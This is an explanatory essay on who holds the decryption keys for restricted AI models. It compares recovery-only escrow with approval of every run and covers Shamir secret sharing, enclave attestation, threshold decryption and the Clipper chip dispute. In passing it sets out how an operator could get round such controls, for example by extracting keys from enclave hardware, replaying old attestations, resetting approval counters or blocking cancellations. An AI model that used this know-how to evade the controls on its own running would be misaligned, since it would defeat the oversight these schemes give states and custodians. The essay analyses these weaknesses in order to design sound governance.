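# Custodians of AI Model Keys: Emergency Recovery or Approval of Every Run

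## What a key custodian does for a restricted AI model

A key custodian is an outside party that holds secret key material for someone else's encrypted data or has the power to approve the use of that material. In AI governance, the encrypted data would be a model. Two or more states might agree to restrict a powerful AI model so that it runs only under certain conditions or on certain machines. The operator, the state or company that has the model and the computers to run it, would keep the model encrypted, and custodians acceptable to all parties would help control the key.

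The role of outside key custodians could be small or large. They might only keep a spare key in case the operator loses its own, or the operator might need their consent every time it runs the model. People describe both arrangements as "holding the keys", although the second gives custodians much more power.

### Weights and the model key

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the weights. After training, they are stored in files that can be copied like any others.

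Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's help. Some companies publish their weights deliberately. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which argues for more such releases, points out that any firm with servers can then offer the model to customers. Developers lose control once the weights are public, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

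Whoever steals the weights of a leading model avoids the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train one, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda written by researchers at the security firm Irregular, RAND and other organisations. The thief can also remove the safeguards, because many of a model's refusals depend on its weights. Researchers have removed these refusals with a little further training while keeping the model's abilities. A clever prompt may get past a safeguard for one conversation, but someone with the weights can make a permanently unrestricted copy. An agreement between states that limits one copy of a model therefore achieves little if a second copy is running somewhere else.

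Encryption scrambles a model's files with a secret key, here called the model key, and the files are useless without it. Who can use the key therefore matters much more than who has the files. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for running AI on ordinary devices, describes a small-scale version of this. The vendor's server sends each registered device a token containing the decryption key, encrypted so that only that device's protected hardware can open it. If someone copies the weight file to another device, decryption fails there. Copying the token as well does not help, because the hardware identifier inside it does not match the new device.

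This protection has two gaps. First, an operator that kept an unencrypted copy from before the agreement can use it without any custodian knowing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out ways to pause AI development worldwide, addresses this with chips that encrypt the weights during training, so that no readable version leaves the chip. Second, current systems must decrypt the weights to compute with them, so the weights are readable in the machine's memory whenever the model runs.

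### Protecting and sharing the key

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. Another computer sends it something to decrypt or sign and receives only the result. An HSM can guard the model key well, but it is much too small to run a large model. Gekker and colleagues discuss a "secure weight module" that would put what is effectively a full AI processor inside a similar tamper-resistant casing, but they think it is several years from production.

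For now, then, the model has to run somewhere else. The usual candidate is a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Technical papers mostly call this a "trusted execution environment", and Intel, AMD and Amazon all sell versions. The weights are readable only inside the enclave, and the hardware blocks access from the rest of the machine, even for administrators.

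Before sending a key to an enclave, an outsider needs to know that it is one. Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software it is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with its own key. Before releasing the key to the enclave, the outsider compares this fingerprint with that of the program both sides agreed on. The commercial standard described in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) uses the same principle.

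When there are several custodians, a quorum is the number who must act together. It is written t-of-n, where t is the number required and n is the total. With a 3-of-5 quorum, any three custodians can act even if the other two are missing or unwilling. The blocking minority is the smallest group that can prevent a quorum by refusing. It has n − t + 1 members, which is three here. With a 5-of-5 quorum, the blocking minority falls to one, so every custodian has a veto and an accident to any one of them stops the whole group from acting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a supervising processor and a tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips, and allows for a "quorum of states" to set the rules that the processor enforces.

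### The silent-custodian test

The two arrangements differ in whether the operator can run the model when its own equipment is working but no custodian responds.

Under recovery-only custody, the operator can run the model without the custodians. It has its own working model key, perhaps in an HSM on its premises, and the custodians hold only what is needed to restore that key after a loss. If the operator loses its key and the custodians don't respond, it may lose the model.

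Under per-use authorization, the operator cannot run the model without the custodians' approval. The test covers silence as well as refusal because the reason for a missing approval makes no difference to the operator. A custodian may object to the run, have lost its network connection, or have closed down.

The word "today" in the test needs care because approvals vary in scope. A run is whatever one approval covers, which could be a single query, a session, one loading of the weights into memory, or a fixed period. If custodians approved a month's use yesterday, the model can run this afternoon without further action from them, so the test should be applied when the last approval has expired.

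The test is useful when a proposal's wording suggests a different power from the one its mechanism gives custodians. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes "model locking", under which a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators would issue the decryption keys. More advanced versions could require several parties to authorise a release jointly. The laboratory that trained the model could still test it without asking anyone, and according to the paper, locking does not prevent misuse inside the laboratory. The model can therefore run there while the custodians are silent. They control only its release to other places, although "issuing the keys" sounds like per-use authorization.

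### Restoring, refusing and reading

"Holding a key" can refer to three different powers. A custodian may be able to restore the operator's access after a loss, refuse access, or read the weights itself. An arrangement can grant any one of these powers without the other two.

Custodians who hold pieces of a spare model key can restore access to the model, but they cannot refuse it, because the operator has its own key for daily use. If the procedure rebuilds the spare key only inside the operator's HSM, the custodians also cannot read the weights, because the key never appears outside the module and they have no copy of the encrypted files. A quorum that broke this procedure by rebuilding the key on its own equipment could read the weights if it also obtained the files.

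Custodians could also be given only the power to refuse a run. Each could hold a key that signs approvals, and the enclave would load the weights only after receiving enough valid signatures for that run. Signatures cannot decrypt the weights, so the custodians would learn nothing about them. They would also have no spare copy of the model key if the operator lost it.

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) similarly separates the power to block a run from the right to read its result, in a design for jobs to which several parties contribute. For each run, every party encrypts its own keys in a fresh package that only the attested processor can open. A job that depends on a party's input cannot proceed without that party's package. A separate entry in the job's description names the parties who receive the key to the finished model, and a party whose input is required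 need not be among them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) see the same possibility when one country tests another's model. An enclave could run only code that both sides had approved, and give neither side the other's secrets.

An inspector who is only allowed to read the decrypted weights might examine them on the operator's premises, under supervision, and take nothing away. The inspector could not stop a run or restore anything lost. Few operators would agree to this if the inspector worked for a rival, because a rival that copied the weights and kept them would have the model.

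The user's rights divide in the same way. Petrie and colleagues describe giving another state "irrevocable private black box access" to a model. The receiving state could run the model privately on its own devices but could not alter it or pass it on, and the developer could not withdraw permission. The hardware is much the same as for per-use authorization, but the design deliberately omits the power to refuse.

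A government can refuse access to a model without holding a key. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every user outside the country from two new models, as the head of a security company recounts in TechRadar's *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks*. Anthropic could not reliably tell where its users were, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and access returned two and a half weeks later. The order worked because Anthropic is subject to American law and complied. No one has that kind of legal authority over a state that operates its own model. A key is attractive in that case because a custodian's refusal would take effect without the operator's cooperation.

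In practice, a key custodian's control over a model depends on hardware in the operator's own building. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. Gekker and colleagues write that today's enclaves were not designed to withstand sustained attack by the most capable adversaries, and they cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance at that level would take 18 months to four years to develop. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort.

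These doubts matter far more under per-use authorization, because an operator that extracts the key or the weights no longer needs the custodians. An operator under recovery-only custody already has the model key, so it gains nothing by breaking into its own enclave to get it.

### Criteria and current adoption

The two arrangements differ on four criteria. Control is the custodians' ability to stop a run that the agreement forbids. Intrusiveness is how far the operator must open its equipment, premises and work to outsiders. Availability in a crisis is whether the operator can still run the model when custodians are unreachable or when it needs an answer within minutes. Intelligence from requests is what a custodian can infer about the operator's activities from the content, number and timing of the requests it sees.

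No government or treaty body appears to have adopted either arrangement as of early December 2026. The United States and China agreed in September to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but their planned channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operating in mid-November (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September, but it is voluntary and relies on internal controls and outside auditors (Mondaq, *Trump's AI Accord*).

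## How recovery-only custody works

Recovery-only custody protects an operator from losing a model because it lost the key. A model key is short enough to fit on a smartcard, but an operator that loses its only copy can't decrypt the model, however many copies of the encrypted files it has. *The U.K.'s Plan for Electronic Eavesdropping Poses Cybersecurity Risks* (Landau, Blaze and Bellovin, 2026) describes the same danger on a small scale. Apple's strongest protection for cloud backups keeps the decryption key on the user's own devices, and nobody can help a user who loses it.

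### Making the backup

The operator's HSM generates the model key from random numbers and keeps it inside. Because the module may fail or burn, the operator needs a copy of the key elsewhere, and that copy should leave the module only in encrypted form. The operator therefore creates a second key, the recovery key, used only to protect backups of the model key, and keeps the encrypted backup in several places. Each custodian receives a piece of the recovery key, called a share, and never has the whole key.

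The recovery key can be a pair, with a public half that encrypts and a private half that decrypts. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes this design for wiretapping. The sender encrypts a message's key a second time, under an escrow agent's public key, and sends the extra copy with the message. An operator could likewise use the public half to back up a new model key at any time, while the shares of the private half stayed in the custodians' safes.

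Separate couriers should carry the shares, and the custodians should be far enough apart that one fire, burglary or court order cannot reach a quorum. The operator should wait until every share has arrived before it starts using the key, because a failure in the first week would otherwise be permanent. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), which covers the master signing key of the internet's naming system, has a similar rule.

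### Shamir's secret sharing

Cutting the key into five pieces would work badly because recovery would need all five, and each piece would reveal a fifth of the key. Physical locks would also be impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

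Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. For a 3-of-5 quorum, the HSM chooses a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each custodian one other point on it.

Real keys are enormous numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with small ones. This example works modulo 17, which means replacing every result with its remainder after division by 17. Suppose the secret is 7 and the HSM picks 3 and 5 at random as the other coefficients. The polynomial is f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x², and custodian number x receives f(x).

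| Custodian | f(x) before reduction | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 33 | 16 |
| 3 | 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 99 | 14 |
| 5 | 147 | 11 |

The secret is f(0). For every parabola, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), so the first three custodians can compute 3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7. Other groups of three use other multipliers. Custodians 3, 4 and 5 use 10, −15 and 6 and get 100 − 210 + 66 = −44, which is also 7 modulo 17.

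Suppose that only custodians 1 and 2 conspire. Their shares reduce the formula to 45 − 48 plus the third share, so the secret is the third share minus 3, but they do not know the third share. If it were 3, the secret would be 0, and the parabola 5x + 10x² would fit both of their shares. If it were 10, the secret would be 7. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one possible third share, and because the HSM chose the coefficients at random, all 17 are equally likely. The two shares therefore contain no information about the secret, so a faster computer would not help the conspirators.

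Shamir recommends n = 2t − 1 for protecting keys, which 3-of-5 satisfies. The key survives the loss of any two shares, and a thief with two shares learns nothing about the key. Requiring all the shares is riskier. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for cryptographers, divided the key to its online election among three trustees and needed all three to decrypt the result. According to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one trustee lost his key and the association had to annul the election. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results* reports that the association then decided two of three would be enough.

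### Checking and refreshing the shares

A custodian who receives the number 15 cannot tell from the number alone whether it is a true share, a copying error or a fake. Verifiable secret sharing lets the custodian check the share without rebuilding the key. In one version, Feldman's scheme, the operator raises a fixed number to each of the polynomial's coefficients and publishes the results.

Powers of 8 modulo 103 suit the example because they repeat every 17 steps. The operator publishes 8⁷, 8³ and 8⁵, which are 72, 100 and 14. Custodian 1 multiplies the three numbers and gets 66 modulo 103. It then raises 8 to the power of its share, 15, and also gets 66, because multiplying powers of 8 adds their exponents and 7 + 3 + 5 = 15. If the operator had given Custodian 1 a share of 12 instead, it would have got 81 and known that something was wrong. Custodian 2 squares the 100 and raises the 14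 to the fourth power before multiplying, to match f(2) = 7 + 3·2 + 5·4.

With numbers this small, anyone could work out that 72 is 8⁷ and learn the secret. With numbers as large as those used in practice, no known method lets a conventional computer work back from the power to the exponent in any useful time. Shamir's scheme alone would withstand unlimited computing power, but adding Feldman's check makes the secret's safety depend on this calculation remaining hard.

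The check shows that the shares all lie on one polynomial and determine one secret, but the backup protected by that secret might contain the wrong model key. Only a rehearsal in which a quorum restores the key inside a spare HSM and the operator uses it to load the model tests everything.

Shares can also disappear unnoticed when an office moves or an official retires. IANA's policy requires recovery shareholders to prove each year that they still have theirs. A custodian of a model key could prove this remotely by using its share as a private signing key. The operator would send a fresh random number, and the custodian would sign it. Anyone could then check the signature against the published powers without learning the share.

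If a custodian leaves or a thief may have copied a share, the operator can issue new shares of the same secret. Shamir points out that this requires only a new polynomial with the same constant term. In the example, 7 + 4x + x² gives new shares of 12, 2, 11, 5 and 1, and the first three still recover 7. Suppose a thief copied custodian 1's old share, 15, and later steals the new shares of custodians 2 and 3. The formula gives 45 − 6 + 11 = 50, which is 16 modulo 17, the wrong key. To succeed, the thief must collect three shares from the same set. Custodians must destroy their old shares, because any three of them still recover the secret.

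Custodians can also refresh shares among themselves. Each custodian deals out shares of a random polynomial whose constant term is zero, and everyone adds the numbers they receive to their existing share. The secret stays the same, and nobody has to rebuild it.

### Stale backups

An intact backup can be out of date. When the operator retrains its model, it will probably encrypt the new weights under a new model key. It may also re-encrypt unchanged weights under a new key, either on a schedule or because it suspects a leak. Unless it deposits a new backup each time, the custodians can restore only the key to an earlier set of files. Their shares would still pass every check described above, so the operator might discover the problem only after a disaster.

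With a public recovery key, the operator can make a new backup without involving the custodians, but someone still has to make it. The software in the secure enclave could do this automatically, because the enclave has the model key in memory when it loads the weights. The software could encrypt a backup and then stop until the operator had stored it. Attestation would let the custodians confirm that the enclave was running software that does this.

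Old backups are also a risk because a retired model may still be dangerous, and a quorum can open it as long as the shares and files exist. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) stresses that owners need control over when recoverable keys are destroyed. It warns that, over the years, a company holding such keys might relax its security, go bankrupt or sell itself to a competitor, and a government custodian might change its alliances.

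### Triggering a recovery

Escrow ordinarily means that a third party keeps something and hands it over only when a condition is met. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, adopted this dictionary definition for its key-escrow standard. A custody agreement must state the condition precisely. For a model key, the condition might be that the HSM has been destroyed, has failed, has erased its contents after detecting tampering, or can no longer be opened because the operator has lost the credentials. An inspector can check whether any of these has happened. An urgent need to use the model would not qualify, because the operator already has a working key.

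The operator's own statement should not be enough, because it could come from an impostor with stolen credentials or a faction that had seized the operator's offices. The operator might also lie. If the agreement allowed the model key in only one declared HSM, the operator could falsely report that HSM lost and obtain a second working copy of the key for a secret site. An inspector from outside the operator should therefore examine the failed HSM, see any remains destroyed, and confirm the identity of the replacement.

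The paperwork could resemble the US government's procedure for the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones. According to the Department of Justice (1994), an agency that wanted a key for a wiretap had to name the people involved, certify its legal authority and how long that authority lasted, and give the chip's serial number. A lawyer on the case had to confirm separately that the wiretap was authorised. A request for a model key could name the responsible officials, the version of the key, the failed HSM and its replacement. The inspector could vouch for the request separately, as the lawyer did.

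Confirming who is requesting a key is difficult. Abelson and colleagues noted in 1997 that people forge passports, and that electronic identification depends on keys, so someone who steals one official's signing key can use it to request many other keys. They thought recovery inside a single business was safer because the people involved usually know one another. An agreement with one operator and five custodians might be small enough for officials to meet in person.

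Once satisfied, each custodian in the quorum encrypts its share so that only the replacement HSM can read it. The HSM combines the shares to rebuild the recovery key, uses it to decrypt the backup of the model key, and then erases the recovery key. The operator then replaces both keys, because the old shares have been out of their safes and several people have handled them. It re-encrypts the weights under a new model key, deletes the old files, and sends the custodians shares of a new recovery key.

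### Surviving copies and dishonest quorums

A recovered key is useless without an encrypted copy of the weights, and a fire that destroys the HSM may also destroy the storage in the same building. Secret sharing is a poor way to protect the weight files because each share is as large as the original, so five custodians would each have to store hundreds of gigabytes or more. Keeping ordinary encrypted copies at several sites is much cheaper.

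But the custodians become more dangerous as the operator spreads those copies more widely. A dishonest quorum can rebuild the recovery key on a laptop, and then needs only the encrypted backup and the encrypted weights to steal the model. Asking custodians to store these files would make recovery convenient, but it would also make this kind of theft easy. The founder of an encryption company makes a similar point about Microsoft in CyberScoop, arguing that a customer no longer has exclusive control once another party holds both the encrypted data and the key.

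One defence is to encrypt the backup a second time under a key that only the operator holds. A quorum that rebuilt its own key then could not decrypt the backup alone. However, the operator would have to store the extra key where it would survive the loss of the HSM, which brings back part of the original problem.

Recovery-only custody gives other states no direct protection from the operator, because the custodians cannot stop a run and may never hear of one. Other states might still benefit indirectly, because an operator that trusts its backup has less reason to hide an unprotected copy and may accept a ban on such copies more readily. But they also face the risk that a quorum of custodians leaks the weights to someone outside the agreement.

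### The key-escrow dispute

The US government announced the Clipper chip in April 1993 to give the public strong encryption for telephone calls while keeping the ability to listen in with legal authority. Denning and Smid described the system in *Key Escrowing Today* in 1994. Denning had reviewed it from outside, and Smid managed the programme.

Every chip had its own 80-bit key, which a computer in a secure facility split into two components. Each component alone was a random number, and the two together gave the key. NIST held one and a division of the Treasury held the other, so both custodians belonged to the US executive branch. The scheme was a 2-of-2 quorum, with backup copies at each agency to guard against loss.

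During a call, the chip also transmitted the key to that call, encrypted under the chip's own key. If police with a valid wiretap came across an encrypted conversation, they asked both agencies for their key components. Officers from each agency brought the components on disks to the listening site, where a special machine combined them and decrypted the call. The police had to erase the key when their authority to listen expired.

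In its approval notice, NIST (1994) reported that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way round the escrow on a prototype of a related device, which accepted a transmission only if a 16-bit checksum was right. He could find a false value that passed in about 65,000 attempts, or 42 minutes, and the two agencies' components would then have been useless to the police. Denning and Smid replied that this was too slow for live telephone calls and that production devices would limit the number of failed attempts. Clipper users had a reason to defeat the escrow because it served someone else, a reason that an operator under recovery-only custody would not have because the escrow is its own backup.

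In a 1997 paper, Abelson and colleagues examined the wider schemes that followed. Governments wanted access to nearly all encrypted communications and files within two hours, at any time of day, without the owner's knowledge. The researchers estimated that this could involve thousands of key-holding organisations, more than 17,000 American law-enforcement agencies and hundreds of billions of keys. They concluded that nobody knew how to build such a system securely. The US government abandoned key escrow in 2000.

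When the demand for access returned, Abelson and colleagues argued in 2015 that granting it would now do more damage. By then they could cite more cases, including one in which unknown people used the lawful-interception feature of a Vodafone telephone switch to listen to 100 senior members of the Greek government for ten months in 2004 and 2005. Rapid access would also rule out the usual protections for very valuable keys, which are storing them offline or splitting them among several holders.

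The 1997 paper treats owners' own key backups differently, accepting that a business may need to recover the key to stored data that it cannot reproduce. It mentions secret sharing among several people as one way to do this. The owner decides who may recover a key, knows when it happens, and seldom needs it at short notice. Model weights are also stored data, and are very expensive to reproduce. The objections about secrecy, speed and scale therefore mostly do not apply to recovery-only custody, in which one operator openly asks a few custodians for its own key.

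Other objections still apply. Abelson and colleagues argue that adding a recovery feature makes any system less secure, because it creates another path to the data. Insiders can abuse that path, and stored keys attract thieves. In one example from the 2015 paper, someone stole the secret values behind the login devices of RSA, a security company, in 2011. The encrypted weights of a leading AI model would be at least as tempting to thieves.

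Defenders of escrow answered that good design could contain these risks. Denning and Smid emphasised that no single person or agency could recover a Clipper key, that the officers who kept the key components had no machine that could use them, and that it took two people to open the safes. They acknowledged that they had not assessed how well these safeguards would work. Commercial systems did more to meet the owner's needs. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* includes one in which users chose the companies that held their split keys.

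The argument resumed in 2016, after Apple announced a vault in which iPhone users could store data behind HSMs that even Apple could not open. In *Apple's Cloud Key Vault and Secure Law Enforcement Access*, Tait (2016) continued an exchange with the critics about the vault's implications for police access. According to Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, he thought the vault reopened the question. They replied in Lawfare that the vault contained no key belonging to Apple, so it did not show how an outsider could hold one safely. They added that using a private key repeatedly makes theft or loss much more likely. This favours recovery-only custody, where custodians might not use their shares for years.

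The 2015 paper also raised the questions of whether the United States and China could agree on a single escrow agent, and whether one government's consent would be enough to release a key. A quorum avoids the need for a single agent, but dividing the custodians equally between the two sides does not work. If each side appoints three of six custodians, the operator's rival can rebuild the recovery key alone when the threshold is three, and can block recovery when it is four or more. The rival's custodians would have a strong reason to block recovery just after the operator had lost its key.

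To prevent a rival that appoints r of the n custodians from rebuilding the key or blocking recovery, the threshold t must satisfy r < t ≤ n − r. A 3-of-5 quorum with two custodians from each side and one neutral meets this condition. The neutral custodian has great influence, because it can help the operator recover a lost key or help the rival read the weights.

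## How approval of every run works

Custodians of a spare key might go years without touching their shares, but under per-use authorization, they or software acting for them must respond before the operator can use the model. Suppose at least three of the five custodians in the last example (two from each side and one neutral) must approve each time the operator loads a restricted model into a secure enclave. The operator has the encrypted weights and the machines, but no working copy of the model key. To set this up, an enclave running agreed software could generate the key, encrypt the weights with it, and pass the key only to the custodians' equipment.

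### From request to release

An official signs the operator's request, which names the model version, the enclave, the length of the run and perhaps its purpose. The signature proves only that the signer had the official's signing key. The stated purpose could still be false, and a thief with the key could send an identical request.

Each custodian replies with a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The enclave must include this number in its attestation, so the custodian knows that the attestation is newer than the challenge. Otherwise, the operator could record a good attestation, replace the software and then send the old attestation. A custodian that accepts an old number again loses this protection. The enclave can combine all five custodians' numbers into one fingerprint and answer them with a single attestation.

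The enclave also creates a temporary pair of keys for receiving the model key. The chip signs a report containing the software's fingerprint, the combined challenge and the public half of the temporary pair. If the server's ordinary processors and its AI chips both handle the weights, the custodians need evidence from both. The report proves only that it was signed with the chip's key, and Help Net Security points out that the signature would look just as valid if an attacker had extracted that key from the hardware. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on enclave hardware, and the operator has physical access because the hardware is in its own building.

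The custodians then compare the report with a policy that lists the accepted models, software fingerprints and hardware types, and check that the manufacturer has not withdrawn its trust in the chip. A match shows that the enclave is running the software the parties approved, but that software may still be unsafe. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* warns that if a program can export the weights, approving it does not remove that function. Reviewers must find such functions before they approve the fingerprint.

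The policy check can also block an honest operator. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, a guide to running models in enclaves, notes that changes to the surrounding software can change the attestation evidence and therefore the decision to release the key. An operator that installs an urgent security patch might be unable to reload the model until the custodians approve the new fingerprint.

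Next, each custodian decides whether to approve the run. A signed approval should cover only this request, this enclave and this period, so that nobody can reuse it for another run. Three valid approvals prove that three custodians' signing keys were used. They are much weaker evidence of three independent judgements if every custodian relies on the same contractor's server to check the attestation, because whoever controls that server can deceive them all. If officials deliberate for two days, the operator could change the software in the meantime, so the custodians should demand a fresh attestation just before the release.

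Finally, the custodians' equipment encrypts the model key with the temporary public key from the report. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so anyone who intercepts the message cannot read it. A machine that passed off another machine's genuine attestation as its own would receive a model key it could not decrypt. If the enclave restarts before the message arrives, it loses the private key and the operator must start again.

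### Running, expiry and erasure

The enclave decrypts the weights and should check that they match the approved model, because encryption alone does not prevent someone from altering them. *Tessera* (2026), a design for feeding encrypted weights into small AI processors, warns that a few changed bits can reduce a model's accuracy without being noticed or cause errors an attacker chooses. It proposes, as future work, a tree of fingerprints that would let the processor check the weights against a single value stored in the enclave.

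Once the enclave has the key, the custodians cannot take it back. The key and the readable weights are in the machine's memory, and the custodians depend on the enclave's software to stop the run. If they approve a run for 24 hours and change their minds after ten minutes, they could send a cancellation, but the operator controls the network and could block it. Requiring a new approval every hour avoids this weakness, because the software stops if no approval arrives and an operator that disconnects the network ends its own run, but the custodians still cannot force the run to stop within the hour.

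An approval that expires requires a clock that the operator cannot set back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes accurate timekeeping in its requirements for a processor that supervises an AI chip. An approval could instead cover a number of queries, which requires a counter rather than a clock. But the counter must survive a restart, or the operator could restore an earlier state of the machine and use the same allowance twice. Some chips already prevent a similar trick with old firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. They store a version number in protected memory and reject firmware with a lower one.

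When the approval expires, the enclave must erase the decrypted weights as well as the key, because the decrypted weights can be used without the key. It can then send the custodians a signed statement that it has done so. The statement shows that the approved software reached the erasure step, but it does not rule out that someone copied the weights earlier.

Hardware could also erase secrets during an attack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests research on memory that wipes itself when it detects unauthorised access, and on enclosures that delete keys and weights when someone tries to break in. Adapting existing enclosures for AI chips could take substantial work, partly because the chips produce much more heat than ordinary computer hardware and the enclosure must let it out.

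### What counts as a run

The meaning of "approval of every run" depends on what the agreement says one approval covers. The table compares four possibilities for a single enclave that answers ten queries a second and restarts every ten days, with an average of 50 queries per user session.

| One approval covers | Approvals needed in 30 days | How long the model can continue after the custodians stop approving |
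|---|---|---|
| A query | 25,920,000 | Until it finishes the current answers |
| A session | 518,400 | Until the open sessions end |
| A loading of the weights | 3 | Until the next restart, up to 10 days |
| A month | 1 | Up to 30 days |

People could not review ten queries a second, so software would have to approve each one. Scher and Thiergart describe a classifier, a small AI model that checks inputs and outputs for prohibited content. An AI chip would work only after receiving authorization for a batch of inputs that the classifier had checked. They estimate that the classifier would cost less than 10 per cent as much to run as the main model. The custodians would agree on the classifier in advance and leave individual decisions to it.

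To approve each query, custodians would sign a permission before each answer, but they would not release the key each time. The enclave would keep the model loaded, because decrypting and loading hundreds of gigabytes of weights for every question would be far too slow. A custodian's refusal would therefore work only if the enclave's software enforced it. An operator that broke into the enclave would get the same weights whether custodians approved every query or only once a month.

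Queries also vary greatly in size. One might ask for a single word and another might start an AI agent that works for hours, so each approval needs a limit on computation or output. Sessions need a maximum length, because an operator could otherwise open one on the first day of the agreement and never close it.

Approval per loading suits the hardware well, because the enclave needs the model key only when it decrypts the weights. *Tessera* also provides one key per loading. But the operator decides when to restart a working enclave. If one approval lets the enclave keep the weights loaded indefinitely, an enclave that runs for a year needs fewer approvals than it would if each approval expired after a month. After a power failure, though, the operator needs another approval just to resume the same work.

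A monthly approval is a compromise between the two arrangements. It is a licence, a signed permission to run the model for a stated time or amount of use. The licence must also state how many copies the operator may run. Otherwise the operator could start with one enclave and have a thousand by the end of the month without another request.

### Releasing a key to an enclave

The sequence above, which releases the model key to an attested enclave, is the design closest to commercial use. Between runs, a server called a key broker usually stores the whole key, so whoever takes over the broker can release the key without the other custodians. The custodians could put the key in an HSM that requires three signatures, but the HSM would still be a single device, and the country where it is located could seize it or switch it off.

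### Threshold decryption

In threshold decryption, each custodian uses its share of the custodians' key to perform part of the decryption, and nobody ever assembles the whole key. Blockchain Commons promotes a similar division of responsibility for digital currency, so that no party has all the key material.

This example reuses the numbers from the recovery example, where the secret was 7, the five shares were 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11, and the published value was 8⁷, which is 72 modulo 103. For per-use authorization, the custodians would create the secret jointly. Each would deal out shares of its own random number and add up the shares it received, as in a share refresh. The secret would be the sum of the custodians' random numbers, and neither the operator nor any custodian would ever know it.

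Suppose an enclave is locking a model key so that only a quorum can unlock it. It picks a random number, say 2, and computes 8² = 64 and 72² = 34, both modulo 103. It scrambles the model key with 34, stores the 64 beside the result, and erases the 2 and the 34. Someone who knew the secret 7 could recover the 34, because 64⁷ is also 34 modulo 103.

When the custodians approve a run, each raises 64 to the power of its share. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 get 30, 66 and 100. The enclave combines these answers with the same multipliers that recovered the secret before, 3, −3 and 1, but now uses them as exponents:

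30³ × 66⁻³ × 100 = 34 (modulo 103)

The enclave can now unscramble the model key, although nobody has calculated the 7. The three answers open only this package and reveal nothing useful about the shares when the numbers are of realistic size. The custodians must still encrypt their answers to the enclave's temporary key, because anyone who collected all three could also unscramble the model key. Each custodian can also attach a proof that it used its true share, so that a false answer can be detected.

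Threshold decryption protects the custodians' key from theft by any group smaller than a quorum. During a run, however, it protects the model no better than having a broker release the key, because either way the enclave ends up with the model key and the readable weights.

### Encrypting the weights to named chips

Scher and Thiergart describe encrypting the weights with the public keys of the chips that will run them. In practice, each chip would receive its own encrypted copy of the model key, much like the device tokens in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*. Other states would then know where the model could run.

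The listed chips can decrypt the model whenever the operator likes, without the custodians' consent. The operator needs their consent only to add a chip or replace a broken one. Ordinary use would require approval only if the chips also needed a licence that expired. Petrie and Aarne discuss firmware that stops an AI chip working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically authorises it. A regulator could withhold renewal until auditors had seen evidence that the operator was following the rules.

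An operator with 10,000 approved chips needs to extract the private key from only one of them to decrypt the model and run it on any hardware. Scher and Thiergart think the method is unlikely to withstand physical attacks without substantial hardening of the chips.

Other methods tie the model more closely to the hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes using tiny physical differences between chips as a fingerprint, so that the weights work correctly only on the matching chip. Manufacturers could also build the weights permanently into a chip's transistors. That would make the model hard to copy, but a custodian could not stop the model from running by withholding a decryption key, because the chip would not need one.

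### Splitting the computation

A monitored site can also hold part of the model itself. A large AI model processes its input through a series of layers, each working on the numbers produced by the one before. In another of Scher and Thiergart's proposals, an internationally monitored data centre would perform a small but necessary part of the computation, such as one layer. The operator's machines would do the rest, but they would have to send their intermediate numbers to the data centre and could not finish an answer without the results it sent back.

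Keeping a layer of the model at the monitored site gives the site more lasting control than releasing a key, because the site can stop the model in the middle of an answer. It also lets the operator keep most of its computers hidden from inspectors, even in secret data centres. However, a language model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the operator would normally need the missing layer for each token. If every round trip took 50 milliseconds, the network would add 50 seconds to a 1,000-token answer.

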